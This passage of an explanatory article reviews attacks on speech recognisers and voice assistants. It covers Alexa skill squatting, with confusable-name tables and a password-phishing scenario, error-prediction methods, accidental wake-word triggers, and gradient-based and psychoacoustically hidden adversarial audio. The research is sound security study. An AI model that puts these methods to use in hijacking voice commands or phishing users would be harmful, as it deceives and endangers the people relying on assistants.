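# Adversarial misinterpretation in speech recognition, and whether it can be eliminated

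## How does a voice assistant turn sound into an action?

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software turns recorded speech into text, today almost always with a trained neural network. Voice assistants, dictation programs, call centres and car dashboards all depend on it. Adversarial misinterpretation is the deliberate use of a recogniser's mistakes by someone who gains from them. An attacker can exploit mistakes that recur in ordinary use, for instance by publishing an application under the name that a recogniser tends to output when people ask for a different one. An attacker can also alter a sound so that the machine transcribes something different from what a person hears. Security researchers have demonstrated both. It is still an open question whether better engineering can eliminate such errors or only make them rarer.

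A wrong transcript does harm only through what other software does with the text. One short command is enough to see how.

### One command, from microphone to reply

*Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa* (Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues, 2018) uses the request "Alexa, ask Lyft for a ride," spoken to an Amazon Echo, to explain how Amazon's assistant works. Lyft is a taxi-like service with its own Alexa skill, which is Amazon's term for a third-party voice application. People open a skill by saying its invocation name, in this case "Lyft."

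The Echo's microphone is always on, but at first only a small program on the device uses the sound. This wake-word detector compares roughly the last second of audio with the pattern of one word, "Alexa", and outputs yes or no. If it outputs yes, the device starts sending audio to Amazon's servers. When the detector misses the word, the user has to repeat it. A false detection is worse, because the device sends part of somebody's conversation to Amazon and the system processes whatever comes next as a command.

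Software then converts the sound into features, numbers that suit a neural network better than raw air pressure does. A typical system takes 16,000 pressure values a second, cuts them into overlapping slices of about 25 milliseconds, and measures the energy of each slice in a few dozen frequency bands. The result is a sort of picture of the sound, with time along one side and frequency along the other. This step involves no decision, so it can't produce a wrong answer as such, but detail can go missing. If a running tap covers the faint hiss of the "f" in "Lyft", no later step can recover it from the sound, and the recogniser has to fill the gap from context.

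The recogniser converts the features into text, such as "ask Lyft for a ride". The later components receive only this text, so they cannot check a doubtful word against the recording.

Alexa's servers then choose a skill by turning the text into a structured request, in which the skill is Lyft and the intent (the type of action the user wants) is to order a ride. A wrong word in the skill's name can open another company's skill, and an error later in the sentence can give the right skill an incorrect order. Until April 2017, users had to enable a skill on their account before using it, much like installing a phone app. Kumar and colleagues point out that Amazon then dropped this requirement, so saying a skill's name was enough to open it even if the user had never chosen it.

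Lyft's server receives the request and sends back a sentence about the nearest driver, which Alexa speaks aloud. That sentence is often the user's only sign of what the system did, so if the wrong skill gives a plausible reply, the user has little way to notice the mistake.

Newer assistants use a large language model in place of the table of intents that Alexa had. *Mind the Accent Gap* (Haq, Rudovic and colleagues, 2026) describes one for the British bank NatWest. The recogniser passes a transcript to the language model, which writes a "tool call", an instruction to another program with fields for things like the time period and the filter to apply. The language model receives the customer's words only as a transcript, so the transcript is still the weak point. Other products drop the separate transcript. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenAI's GPT Realtime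 and Google's Gemini Live models among the systems that take speech in and give speech out.

### How a recogniser picks a transcript

Linguists describe pronunciation in phonemes, the units of sound that distinguish one word from another. ARPAbet, a common code for American English, has 39 of them. "Coal" is K OW L and "call" is K AO L, so they differ only in their vowel. "Lyft" and "lift" are both L IH F T, so they sound the same.

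Write x for the features and y for a candidate text. The recogniser looks for the text with the highest probability given the sound:

ŷ = argmax over y of p(y | x)

Bayes' rule splits that probability into two parts:

p(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) × p(y)

The factor p(x | y) measures how well the sound fits the text, and p(y) measures how likely people are to say that text. As an invented example, suppose the speaker slurs a little, so that the sound fits "ask left for a ride" one and a half times as well as "ask Lyft for a ride", but people say "ask Lyft for a ride" fifty times as often. The Lyft version then wins by 50 to 1.5, or about 33 to 1, although the sound fits "left" better. "Lyft" and "lift" sound the same, so p(x | y) is equal for both and the choice between them depends only on p(y).

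This mostly helps, because human speech is sloppy and without p(y) a recogniser would output a lot of nonsense. But it also means that a transcript is never a plain record of the sound, and that the recogniser is biased towards common words over rare or newly coined names that sound like them.

Older recognisers computed the two factors with separate models. Current neural networks estimate p(y | x) directly and learn which word sequences are likely from the transcripts in their training data. Two designs appear often in attack research.

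wav2vec 2.0, from Meta (then Facebook), works on the raw waveform and learns its own features. In its usual speech-to-text form it has a CTC output (connectionist temporal classification). For every slice of about 20 milliseconds, the network gives a probability to each letter and to a "blank" symbol. To get text, the software merges repeated letters and then deletes the blanks, so that "r r _ i i d _ e e" becomes "ride". Many different sequences collapse to the same word, and p(y | x) is the sum of the probabilities of all of them. Each slice gets its letter without reference to the letters chosen for other slices, so CTC systems have a fairly weak sense of language, and engineers often add a separate language model.

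Whisper, from OpenAI, has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns up to 30 seconds of sound into a series of vectors. The decoder then writes the text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, from a vocabulary of more than 50,000, and each choice depends both on the sound and on the tokens already written:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) × …

So Whisper has a built-in language model, and one wrong token can lead to errors in the tokens that follow. But the extra context improves accuracy. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 86 recognisers. In its March 2026 table, the top system has a token-by-token decoder. The best CTC system ranks 34th, though it runs about five times as fast as the top one.

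### Counting the errors

The standard measure of accuracy is the word error rate (WER). One lines up the transcript with the words actually spoken and counts the substitutions (S), deletions (D) and insertions (I), then divides by the number of words spoken (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

If the user says "ask Lyft for a ride" and the transcript is "ask lift for ride", the transcript has one substitution and one deletion for five spoken words, so the WER is 2/5, or 40%. The rate can exceed 100% because a recogniser can insert extra words. Kumar and colleagues found that Alexa transcribed "absentee" as "apps and t", which is one substitution and two insertions for one spoken word, a WER of 300%.

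If a user says "ask Lyft for a ride", the transcripts "ask Lyft for the ride" and "ask lift for a ride" each have one wrong word in five, a word error rate of 20%. The first still gets the user a car, but the second may open a different skill or none.

### How accurate are recognisers now?

Speech recognition is very accurate on easy material. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, measured an error rate of 1.7% for the Chinese model StepAudio 3 ASR in September 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the top non-streaming speech-to-text spot* (2026). ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 had an error rate of 1.6% on a separate test of speech addressed to voice assistants, according to The Decoder's *ElevenLabs and Google dominate Artificial Analysis' updated speech-to-text benchmark*.

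Results differ on harder material. Ayllon and colleagues, of the voice-AI company Hume, tested 40 recognisers on private recordings. Their figures for accents and background sound come from two small sets of online video clips, each an hour long or less. Haq and colleagues recorded 90 people reading banking questions in a quiet setting, then degraded the recordings by computer. *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) adds recordings from a small group of speakers whose accent is missing from most training data.

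| Speech | Recognisers | WER | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean audiobooks | Whisper Large, Conformer Large | about 2–3% | *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* |
| Nepali-accented English | the same two | about 38% | *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* |
| Audiobooks, meetings, earnings calls and speeches | best of 86 | 5.42% | Srivastav and colleagues |
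| Native English | top ten | 4.38–6.96% | Ayllon and colleagues |
| English as a second language (India, Nigeria, the Philippines and others) | the same ten | 6.58–12.96% | Ayllon and colleagues |
| Speech over music | top ten | 2.63–3.96% | Ayllon and colleagues |
| Speech over crowd or traffic noise | the same ten | 12.46–19.51% | Ayllon and colleagues |
| Banking questions, clean | average of all tested | 6.0% | Haq and colleagues |
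| Banking questions, added noise | average of all tested | 11.8% | Haq and colleagues |
| Banking questions, poor device and connection | average of all tested | 28.6% | Haq and colleagues |

Crowd noise reduces accuracy far more than music does, probably because it contains speech. Accent also affects accuracy, even without noise. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026) covers recordings of fourteen English accents. Several recognisers had a gap of more than ten percentage points between their best and worst accents, and results tended to be poor for speakers from Singapore, China, Scotland and India.

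These figures are hard to compare across tests. Before counting errors, testers have to decide whether "Mr." and "mister" are the same word, and in the experiments behind *OpenWER* (2026), the mean WER ranged from 35.7% to 43.4% depending on such rules alone. Some of the low scores on public benchmarks are also suspect. Ayllon and colleagues silenced names and numbers in a well-known set of recordings of the European Parliament, and some recognisers output the missing words anyway, evidently because they had memorised parts of the test. Most of the eleven models given this and three similar checks failed at least one.

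### Accidental, exploited and manufactured errors

Nobody causes an accidental error on purpose, and nobody gained from the two described here. One customer in the NatWest tests asked, "How much have I spent at Tesco last year?", and a recogniser returned "Hi Monte Santesco last year". The assistant gave no answer, and the customer could try again. Other accidental errors are harder to notice. When "60 days" became "sixteen", the assistant added up the spending for the wrong period and reported the result without signalling any uncertainty.

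An exploited error is the same sort of mistake as an ordinary one, except that an attacker has arranged to benefit from it. In skill squatting, the attacker registers a skill under a name that the recogniser confuses with another skill's name. The victim supplies the audio by speaking normally, so the attacker needs only a published skill and no access to the device, the room or the recogniser's code.

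A manufactured error is one that an attacker causes with an adversarial example, an input altered on purpose so that the model misreads it. The attacker has to get this sound into the system. One way is to play it through a loudspeaker near the device, such as a phone in the same room or a television showing the attacker's video. The other is to control a recording that reaches the recogniser as a file, such as a voicemail or an upload. Attacking through a file is much easier because every number in it arrives exactly as the attacker computed it, while a room adds echo and noise.

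When errors are accidental, WER is a decent guide to how often an assistant acts correctly. Among the recognisers that Haq and colleagues tested, those with a lower WER generally produced more correct tool calls (a correlation of −0.93). But WER is imprecise because it counts every word equally. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) reports on 300 workplace recordings containing 1,482 values that must be exactly right, such as phone numbers and file paths. Whisper large-v3 and NVIDIA's Parakeet both had a WER near 10%, but Whisper preserved 87.31% of the values and lost 188, while Parakeet preserved 78.81% and lost 314.

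An ordinary WER is almost useless for judging errors that an attacker causes deliberately, because it is an average over recordings that nobody designed to cause trouble. Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*, fine-tuned public recognisers, including Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 models, by training them further for Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. Using only the public originals, they computed a faint disturbance, with at most about one five-hundredth of the power of the speech, and added it to the recordings. The average WER of the fine-tuned models rose from 16.4% to 92.6%, although the attack never queried those models. It garbled the text but did not plant a chosen command. About a third of the open models that Srivastav and colleagues list build on Whisper, so the starting point for such an attack is widely available.

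Errors that attackers can exploit do occur in ordinary test recordings, but they may barely affect the average error rate. If a skill name accounts for one word in ten thousand and the recogniser gets it wrong every time, the WER rises by only a hundredth of a percentage point, yet nobody who asks for that skill by voice gets it. An attacker also needs to know what a name is misheard as, not just how often. In tests by Haq and colleagues, recognisers got the name of one common British retailer right in just 56.3% of 2,703 utterances. But the transcripts contained 197 different versions of the name, and in about a quarter of cases it was missing altogether, so it is hard to say which false name would be worth registering. The confusion over "60" was much rarer, but it predictably produced "sixteen" or "six".

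## Which ordinary errors can an attacker predict?

In January 2018 Kumar and colleagues looked for Alexa mistakes that were predictable enough for an attacker to use. Recognisers have changed a lot since then, so the numbers are out of date. The method is less dated, because it needs only a recogniser that returns text.

### What Alexa got wrong in 2018

Amazon offered no direct way to submit a sound file and get a transcript back, but it gave the developer of a skill the literal text of whatever users said to that skill. The researchers therefore wrote a skill, "Record This", that replied with the text it received. They then sent recordings to it through Amazon's servers.

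The recordings came from the Nationwide Speech Project, which linguists at Ohio State University created to study American dialects. Sixty people, five men and five women from each of six dialect regions, had read 188 single words such as "mice", "dome" and "nectarine". The paper reports 11,460 recordings, 180 more than 60 times 188, and does not explain the difference. Alexa did not always return the same transcript for the same file, so the team sent each file 50 times. At 400 requests a minute, this took about a day and produced 572,319 transcripts.

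Alexa transcribed 68.9% of the single words correctly. Recognisers can reach error rates of a few percent on whole sentences, but single words are harder because there are no neighbouring words to help. Accuracy varied widely between words. Alexa transcribed "forecast", "robin" and "tiger" correctly every time, but it never correctly transcribed about 9% of the words, including "bean", "calm" and "coal".

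Some of these words would be as little use to an attacker as the British retailer's name that came out in 197 versions. Alexa never got "unadvised" right, for instance, but it produced 147 different wrong versions, among them "hundred biased". "Boil" was also wrong every time, and there 94.3% of the errors were the surname "Boyle". To separate the two cases, Kumar and colleagues used two fractions for each word:

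e = wrong transcripts / all transcripts

m = transcripts with the most common wrong answer / wrong transcripts

They counted an error as systematic if both e and m were above 0.5. Multiplying e by m gives the share of all attempts that end in the predicted wrong answer. For "boil" this is 1 × 0.943, or 94.3%, but a systematic error could have a share just above 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%.

Of the 188 words, 24 (12.8%) passed the test. Another 9.6% were usually wrong but in scattered ways, and 56.4% were usually right with no dominant error. (The paper's introduction presents two of these percentages as shares of the errors, but they are shares of the words.) The remaining 21.3% were usually right, but Alexa tended to make the same error when it got them wrong. The test excludes these words, but a patient attacker might still use them, because a recogniser that turns a popular name into the same wrong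 name one time in ten would affect many users.

Eight of the 24 errors were homophones, such as "sail" and "sale". As with "Lyft" and "lift", the choice depends only on which word the recogniser rates as more likely. In five of the eight cases Alexa picked a proper noun, such as "Maine" for "main" or "Outshyne", a band, for "outshine". People probably ask a voice assistant about bands and places more often than they say "outshine", which would explain these choices, but Amazon's model was closed, so nobody outside the company could check.

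In ten errors, Alexa got a single phoneme wrong. For example, it confused "wet" (W EH T) with "what" (W AH T), which differ only in the vowel. Two more errors came from splitting compound words, as when "superhighway" became "super highway". The researchers could not explain three others, even after listening to every recording: "mill" became "no", "full" became "four" and "earthy" became "Fi". The last of the 24 was a misspelling, "preferrably" for "preferably".

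### From a wrong word to the wrong skill

Skill squatting is like typosquatting, in which someone registers a misspelt version of a popular web address and waits for people to mistype it, but it exploits the speech recogniser's errors instead of the user's. In a later magazine article, Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues (2019) give the example of a skill called "cat facts". Alexa often transcribed "facts" as "fax", so an attacker could publish a skill called "cat fax" and receive requests for "cat facts".

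To see whether this works on voices the attacker has never heard, the team split the sixty speakers at random into two halves. The first half's errors yielded 27 words to attack. For each word, the researchers created one skill with the right name and another with the predicted wrong name. They then used the other thirty speakers' recordings to make requests like "Alexa, ask Boil hello", five times per speaker, and counted how often the second skill opened. The test skills were in a private developer environment, so ordinary users could not open them by accident.

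Halving the number of speakers added four words to the original 24 and removed "preferably", leaving 27. Kumar and colleagues listed all 24 original words in their conference slides.

| Cause of the error | Target skill / squatted skill, with the share of requests that opened the squatted one |
|---|---|
| Homophones | sell/cell 100%; sail/sale 95.0%; accelerate/Xcelerate 93.7%; con/Khan 84.2%; calm/com 67.9%; outshine/Outshyne 21.2%; main/Maine 3.1%; boil/Boyle 0% |
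| One phoneme | coal/call 100%; lung/lang 100%; rip/rap 88.8%; luck/lock 81.9%; dull/doll 80.8%; dime/time 65.2%; wet/what 62.1%; sweeten/Sweden 57.4%; bean/been 17.8%; loud/louder 0% |
| Split compounds | outdoors/out doors 71.0%; superhighway/super highway 19.7% |
| Unexplained | mill/no 84.6%; earthy/Fi 53.3%; full/four 26.8% |
| The four added words | heal/he'll 96.4%; lull/lol 81.9%; meal/meow 18.3%; tube/two 16.7% |

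Of the 27 squatted skills, 18 received more than half of the requests meant for their targets. This is a better summary than the headline result that 25 of the attacks worked at least once, because each pair had about 150 chances to work and "main/Maine" counts as a success at 3.1%.

"Louder" failed completely because it is a built-in Alexa command that turns up the volume, so the misrecognised request never reached a skill. The researchers found no clear explanation for the complete failure of "boil", which is strange because Alexa had transcribed it as "Boyle" nearly every time in the earlier test. They suggest that Alexa chooses from a smaller set of candidates when looking for a skill than when transcribing free speech, which could explain the success rates of 100%. It might also explain the failure of "boil", since the recogniser may be more likely to choose that spelling once a skill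 named "Boil" exists. Success rates for the homophones range from 0% to 100%, so an attacker can't rely on transcripts alone and has to test each name.

It is also uncertain how far the results apply to Amazon's public store. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not publish any squatted skills, and they assumed that the developer environment behaves like the public store. The store already had more than 30 skills called "Cat Facts", and it was unclear how Amazon chose between them.

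The 2019 article describes how an attacker could use a stolen request to get a customer's American Express password. Customers opened the American Express skill by saying "Amex", and those who had not logged in would get a login prompt on their phone. The researchers had noticed that Alexa tended to turn sounds like "ex" into the letter X, and found that if a skill called "Am X" existed, Alexa opened it instead of the real one every time. The false skill could then send a nearly identical prompt and collect the password. The customer would have little reason for suspicion, since the real skill also sends a login prompt.

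### Predicting errors without recordings

An attacker with recordings of only 188 words can find few targets. Only 11 of the 24 systematic errors involved words in the names of real skills, which gave 31 possible targets. Many of the valuable names are brands such as Uber, and collecting recordings of each from dozens of people would be slow and expensive.

Kumar and colleagues therefore looked for patterns in individual sounds. Alexa often turned "luck" (L AH K) into "lock" (L AA K), which suggests that it mistook the vowel AH for AA. If so, it might also turn "duck" (D AH K) into "dock" (D AA K) and "cluck" into "clock", and an attacker could guess this without recordings of "duck" or "cluck".

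This is easy when the right and wrong words have the same number of phonemes. When they don't, one has to decide which phoneme caused the error. Alexa's transcript of "absentee" as "apps and t" shows how the method does it:

| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken | AE | B | S | AH | N | – | T | IY |
| Transcribed | AE | P | S | AH | N | D | T | IY |

First, an algorithm aligns the two sequences so that as few phonemes as possible differ. The transcript has an extra D, which the algorithm attributes to the phoneme just before it, so the model records that N can become N D. The B has no match of its own but sits between two phonemes already accounted for, so the model records that B can become P. If the source of an error is ambiguous, the algorithm discards the error. For example, Alexa once transcribed "consume" (K AH N S UW M) as "film" (F IH L M), where only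 the final M lines up, so the other phonemes can't be matched reliably.

The model predicts an error by replacing one phoneme in a new word with something Alexa is known to confuse it with, then checking whether the result is an English word. For example, "should" (SH UH D) becomes SH OW D, which is "showed".

The researchers tested this on recordings from Forvo, a website where volunteers pronounce words, after removing the words used to train the model. The model made predictions for 12,869 words, and Alexa made a predicted error on 3,606 of them. The paper gives this as 28.8%, but 3,606 divided by 12,869 is 28.0%, so one of the three numbers must be slightly wrong.

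The team sent each recording 50 times and counted a word as correctly predicted if even one transcript matched a predicted error. Most of the words on Forvo also had only one speaker. The 28% is therefore the share of words for which a predicted error can happen at all. The share with an error regular enough to build an attack on is probably a good deal lower. The paper also doesn't compare its predictions with random phoneme swaps, so it's unclear how much of the success is luck.

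Even so, an attacker doesn't need a high hit rate, because they can test the model's shortlist of names before registering any. The model produced at least one possible sound-alike for 16,836 of the 23,238 distinct skill names in the store (72.5%), although the researchers had no recordings to check these against.

They also found 381 pairs of existing skills whose names Alexa was likely to confuse, according to their model. Most looked like coincidences, many of them arising because so many skills offer facts about something. One pair was "Phish Geek", about the rock band Phish, and "Fish Geek", about fish. A user of the first complained in a review that it said things like "Some fish have fangs!" There was no clear evidence that anyone had chosen these names to steal requests, but they show that the confusion reached real users without any attacker's help.

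### Errors that affect some speakers more than others

Alexa was more accurate for women (71.9%) than for men (66.6%), and its accuracy also differed between regions. An attacker can target one group of speakers by exploiting errors that affect only that group. Kumar and colleagues repeated their test for systematic errors within each region and found 11 that affected only one region. When they divided the speakers by gender, they found 12 that affected only men or only women. They call an attack that exploits one of these errors "spear skill squatting", after spear phishing, which sends fraudulent messages to chosen people instead of to everyone.

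Alexa tended to transcribe "fade" as "feed" for speakers from the Mid-Atlantic states. It sent 59.0% of their requests for the skill "Fade" to one called "Feed", but only 14.7% of other people's. It sent 51.1% of men's requests for "Full" to "Four", compared with 11.8% of women's. The difference between groups was statistically significant for 8 of the 11 regional pairs and 10 of the 12 gender pairs. The paper's table labels the 14.7% and 11.8% figures "overall", but they must be for everyone outside the group, as the text describes them, because half the speakers were men and a rate of 51.1% among men would alone put the overall rate above 25%.

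Each region had only ten speakers, so one person with an unusual vowel could shift a regional rate by several points. I would not generalize the 59.0% figure to all speakers of Mid-Atlantic English.

Still, the gap is wide enough to matter for testing. On average across all sixty speakers, about 22% of the requests for "Fade" went to "Feed". A tester who flagged only names that go wrong more than half the time on average would pass "Fade" as safe, even though most requests from the Mid-Atlantic speakers went to the wrong skill. An attacker could use a regional error like this against, for example, a bank whose customers all live in one region. The study also covered only Americans, so it would have missed any errors specific to speakers from places such as Singapore or Scotland.

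No one appears to have repeated the squatting measurements on a current recogniser. *Sok* (2024), a survey of attacks on voice-controlled systems, still lists sound-alike names as a threat, such as "Capital Won" for the bank Capital One, along with a variant that adds "please" to the real name. It describes these attacks but does not measure them again, so it is unclear whether "coal" still opens "Call". Kumar and colleagues thought it unlikely that their list of Alexa's errors would apply directly to other recognisers. An attacker today would have to make a new list, which in 2018 took about a day of queries.

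### Accidental wake-ups

The wake-word detector makes ordinary errors too. Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, reverse-engineered the software of a first-generation Amazon Echo. The detector gives each sound a score between 0 and 1, and the device wakes if the score is above 0.57. While the Echo is playing music or is in a call, the threshold drops to 0.43. With a lower threshold, the device misses fewer real wake words but wakes by mistake more often. No threshold avoids both kinds of error as long as some other sounds score as high as some real wake words.

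Amazon's servers then check the wake word again with a larger model. If they reject it, they signal the Echo to stop sending, but by then it has uploaded one or two seconds of sound, including about half a second from before the supposed wake word. If the servers also mistake the sound for the wake word, the upload can easily last ten seconds or more.

The team counted these mistakes by placing eleven smart speakers from eight manufacturers in a soundproof room, about a metre from a loudspeaker, and taping a light sensor over each speaker's activity light. They played 24-hour samples of television series, news, read speech and dinner-party recordings, each of them twice. Whenever an activity light came on, they replayed the passage ten times. Two reviewers discarded any passage that contained the wake word or a related word, such as "Alexander".

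In thirteen days of English-language audio, "Alexa" had 100 accidental triggers, about one every three hours. "Computer" had 80, "Amazon" 67 and "Echo" 43. Google's speaker had 23 and Apple's 9. Microsoft's Cortana had 198, but Microsoft's servers rejected nearly all of them. For the other wake words, the servers also accepted roughly half of the false triggers. The triggers were often similar phrases, such as "a lesson" for "Alexa" and "a city" for "Hey Siri", but a car horn in *The Simpsons* also triggered "Alexa". Unlike Kumar and colleagues, the team found no noteworthy difference between male and female voices.

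Most of these errors were repeatable. On the Amazon and Google speakers, around 75% of the triggers worked in at least four of the ten replays. The researchers then tried to predict new ones, with a formula that resembles the word error rate but counts phonemes:

L = (s × S + d × D + i × I) / N

Here S, D and I are the numbers of phonemes substituted, deleted and inserted to turn the wake word into the other phrase, and N is the number of phonemes in the wake word. The factors s, d and i weight each kind of change. Their best values were 1.46, 1.30 and 0.24, so an extra sound counts far less than a missing or different one.

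"Alexa" is AH L EH K S AH and "a lesson" is AH L EH S AH N. Turning the first into the second means deleting the K and inserting an N, so the distance is (1.30 + 0.24) / 6, about 0.26. The full version also weights each phoneme separately, since swapping one vowel for another should add less distance than swapping a vowel for a consonant. Those weights average 1, and this example omits them.

The team had synthetic voices read 50,000 English words to the speakers, and ranked the words by their weighted phonetic distance from each wake word. Of the 100 words closest to "Alexa", 24 woke the device, compared with 9 when every change in sound counted equally. For "Computer" the figures were 32 and 17. For "Cortana" the weighting made the predictions worse. These results somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because the researchers first removed triggers that a phonetic distance could not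 explain well, and kept only 255 of 826. Many accidental triggers must have a cause that this formula misses.

The same method works on phrases. It identified "fresh parmesan" and "my cereal" in transcripts of the dinner parties. The first woke devices listening for "Amazon", and the second woke devices listening for "Hey Siri". Such phrases could let an attacker wake a device without saying anything its owner would recognise as a command. Schönherr and colleagues cite work from 2015 in which a phone accepted "cocaine noodles" as "OK Google", and the researchers then sent a text message and opened a website.

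The 2020 paper reports more than 1,000 triggers. The journal version, *Exploring accidental triggers of smart speakers* (Schönherr, Golla and colleagues, 2022), reports more than 350 verified triggers. On their project page, the researchers warn that the examples may no longer work because the companies keep changing their models.

Accidental wake-ups can do harm without any attacker. An Echo in Oregon sent a recording of a private conversation to one of its owner's contacts. Users have sued Apple and Google over such recordings. Thubron reports in *Google agrees to $68 million settlement in voice assistant eavesdropping lawsuit* that Apple agreed in early 2025 to pay $95 million to settle a case about Siri. In Google's case, Google Assistant allegedly started recording without "Hey Google" or "OK Google", an error the industry calls a "false accept". Both companies denied wrongdoing.

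A federal court in California approved Google's settlement on October 13, 2026 (National Law Review, *HEY GOOGLE, THAT’LL BE 68 MILLION!*, 2026). People had filed about 1.49 million claims by the end of September. Buyers of Google devices could expect roughly $18 to $56 each, and people whose conversations the assistant had recorded by mistake or passed to outside reviewers could expect roughly $2 to $10. Amazon was still fighting a similar case in May 2026, arguing that it had clearly and repeatedly disclosed what it did with users' data (Adlin, *Amazon Fights Revival Of Class Claim In Alexa Recording Suit*, 2026). Google settled before trial, so no court established how often its devices woke by mistake.

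## How can altered audio make a recogniser hear other words?

A skill squatter can use only the mistakes a recogniser already makes. An attacker who alters the sound has far more choice, because a computer can search for a change that causes a particular mistake.

### The attack as a search

Suppose a recogniser correctly transcribes a recording x as the text y. To make an adversarial example, an attacker adds a perturbation d, a second signal faint enough that people should barely notice it.

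In an untargeted attack, any wrong transcript will do. The attacker makes the correct text as improbable as possible while keeping d below a limit ε:

maximise −log p(y | x + d), with |d| ≤ ε at every moment

In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular text t, such as a command to open a website. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, used a formula that balances a quiet perturbation against a probable target:

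minimise |d|² + c × [−log p(t | x + d)]

Here |d|² is the sum of the squared values of the perturbation. The term in brackets, called the loss, is zero if the model gives the target text a probability of 1, about 0.7 if the probability is a half, and about 6.9 if it is one in a thousand. A larger c puts more weight on producing the target text and less on keeping the perturbation quiet.

An attacker uses much the same loss as the engineers who train a recogniser. The engineers adjust the model's parameters until the correct texts for a fixed set of recordings become probable, whereas the attacker leaves the parameters unchanged and adjusts the recording.

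Both kinds of search follow the gradient, which is the slope of the loss for each adjustable number. Two seconds of sound at 16,000 values a second contain 32,000 numbers, and the gradient gives the effect of raising each one slightly. The attacker moves every number a tiny step in the helpful direction, recomputes the gradient and repeats. Each change has little effect alone, but the effects add up because all 32,000 push the transcript the same way. Carlini and Wagner found that one step could garble a transcript but could not produce a chosen sentence, because the slope changes too quickly as the audio changes. Their attack took up to 5,000 steps.

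Computing a gradient requires the model's parameters, so this is a white-box attack. A black-box attacker can estimate the gradient by sending the system many slightly different recordings. But Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) report in *SoK: The Faults in our ASRs* (not the 2024 survey with the same prefix) that such attacks needed hundreds of thousands of queries for a single recording. An attacker can use fewer queries by making the adversarial example on a public model and hoping that it transfers to the real one.

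Untargeted attacks are easier but often useless. Carlini and Wagner point out that an attacker gains little by turning "test sentence" into "test sentense". Such attacks are more useful to someone who wants to keep a conversation out of an automatic transcript.

### How loud is the perturbation?

Researchers usually give the loudness of a perturbation as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels:

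SNR = 10 × log₁₀(power of the speech / power of the perturbation)

A higher SNR means a quieter perturbation. At 27 dB, the speech has about 500 (10^2.7) times the power of the perturbation. Power grows with the square of amplitude, the size of the swings in air pressure, so the speech has about √500, or 22, times the amplitude. Nafez and colleagues garbled the output of the fine-tuned Whisper models at roughly 27 dB. At 20 dB, the speech has 100 times the power and 10 times the amplitude.

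Carlini and Wagner instead compared the highest peak of the perturbation with the highest peak of the speech. Their average of −31 dB means that the perturbation's peak was about one thirty-fifth as high. Reversing the sign does not give an SNR, because a perturbation that continues at a steady level through every pause can have a low peak and still contain a fair amount of power.

Neither number is a good guide to what people notice, because a faint hiss in a silent pause is easier to hear than a much stronger hiss under a loud vowel.

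### From strange noises to hidden sentences

The early hidden commands sounded like noise. In *Hidden Voice Commands* (2016), Carlini, Mishra and colleagues made commands that phones could recognise but people mostly could not. A recogniser's features leave out some of the detail that helps people understand speech, so the researchers removed as much of that detail as they could.

Researchers played three distorted voice commands, along with recorded background noise, from about three metres away to a Samsung phone and an iPhone, both running Google's speech recognition. The phones recognised 60% of the distorted commands, compared with 85% of normal ones. People understood 41% of the distorted commands and 81% of the normal ones.

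The results behind those averages varied widely by command. The phones recognised the distorted "OK Google" 95% of the time, while people recognised it only 22% of the time. For "call 911", people recognised the distorted version 94% of the time, more often than the normal one. The researchers had chosen that version because they thought nobody could understand it, but they already knew the command, so they were poor judges of how it sounded to a stranger. They also suspected that Americans recognise this phrase very easily.

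Their second attack used full knowledge of CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser that relied on older statistical models instead of a neural network. Sphinx could recognise a phoneme from far fewer slices than it fills in normal speech, so they shortened the phonemes to about a third of their usual length. One of the commands they made this way took 32 hours to compute. Sphinx recognised it in 82 of 100 plays from a loudspeaker half a metre away in a quiet room. When people tried to transcribe the commands, one of 377 attempts had the right meaning.

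A burst of strange noise might still make someone suspicious. Carlini and Wagner instead hid the target text in an ordinary recording. They attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, a neural recogniser with a CTC output, with ten wrong target sentences for each of 100 recordings. Every attack produced exactly the chosen text. They could also make DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as speech, though this took a louder perturbation. Making it transcribe nothing was easiest, with a perturbation more than 45 dB below the speech.

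These attacks worked only under favourable conditions. Carlini and Wagner knew all of the model's parameters and gave it the altered files directly. When they played the sound through a loudspeaker, the effect disappeared. A little random noise also removed it, unless they made the perturbation about 10 dB louder.

### Hiding a perturbation under louder sound

Two groups then made perturbations harder to hear by using masking, the effect in which a loud tone makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible. MP3 software uses the same effect to save space, by estimating the threshold of hearing for each frequency band at each moment and discarding detail below it. An attacker can put a perturbation below that threshold, because the recogniser's features include the energy there whether or not a person can hear it.

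Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, tried this on Kaldi, an open-source recogniser that combines a neural network with older methods. They had full knowledge of the system and fed the audio files directly into it. The attack succeeded in up to 98% of cases and took less than two minutes for a ten-second clip.

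Twenty-two people typed out what they heard. Their word error rate was 12.59% on the original recordings and 12.61% on the altered ones, and nobody made out the hidden text. A second group, who compared the versions side by side, usually rated the original higher, so the change was not completely inaudible.

The same experiments show that a higher SNR doesn't always lead to better ratings from listeners. When the researchers kept the perturbation strictly within the hearing thresholds, the SNR was 19.4 dB. When they let it exceed the thresholds by up to 20 dB, the SNR rose to 21.8 dB, which should mean a quieter perturbation. Yet listeners rated the strict version at least as highly.

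Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, built masking into the formula itself:

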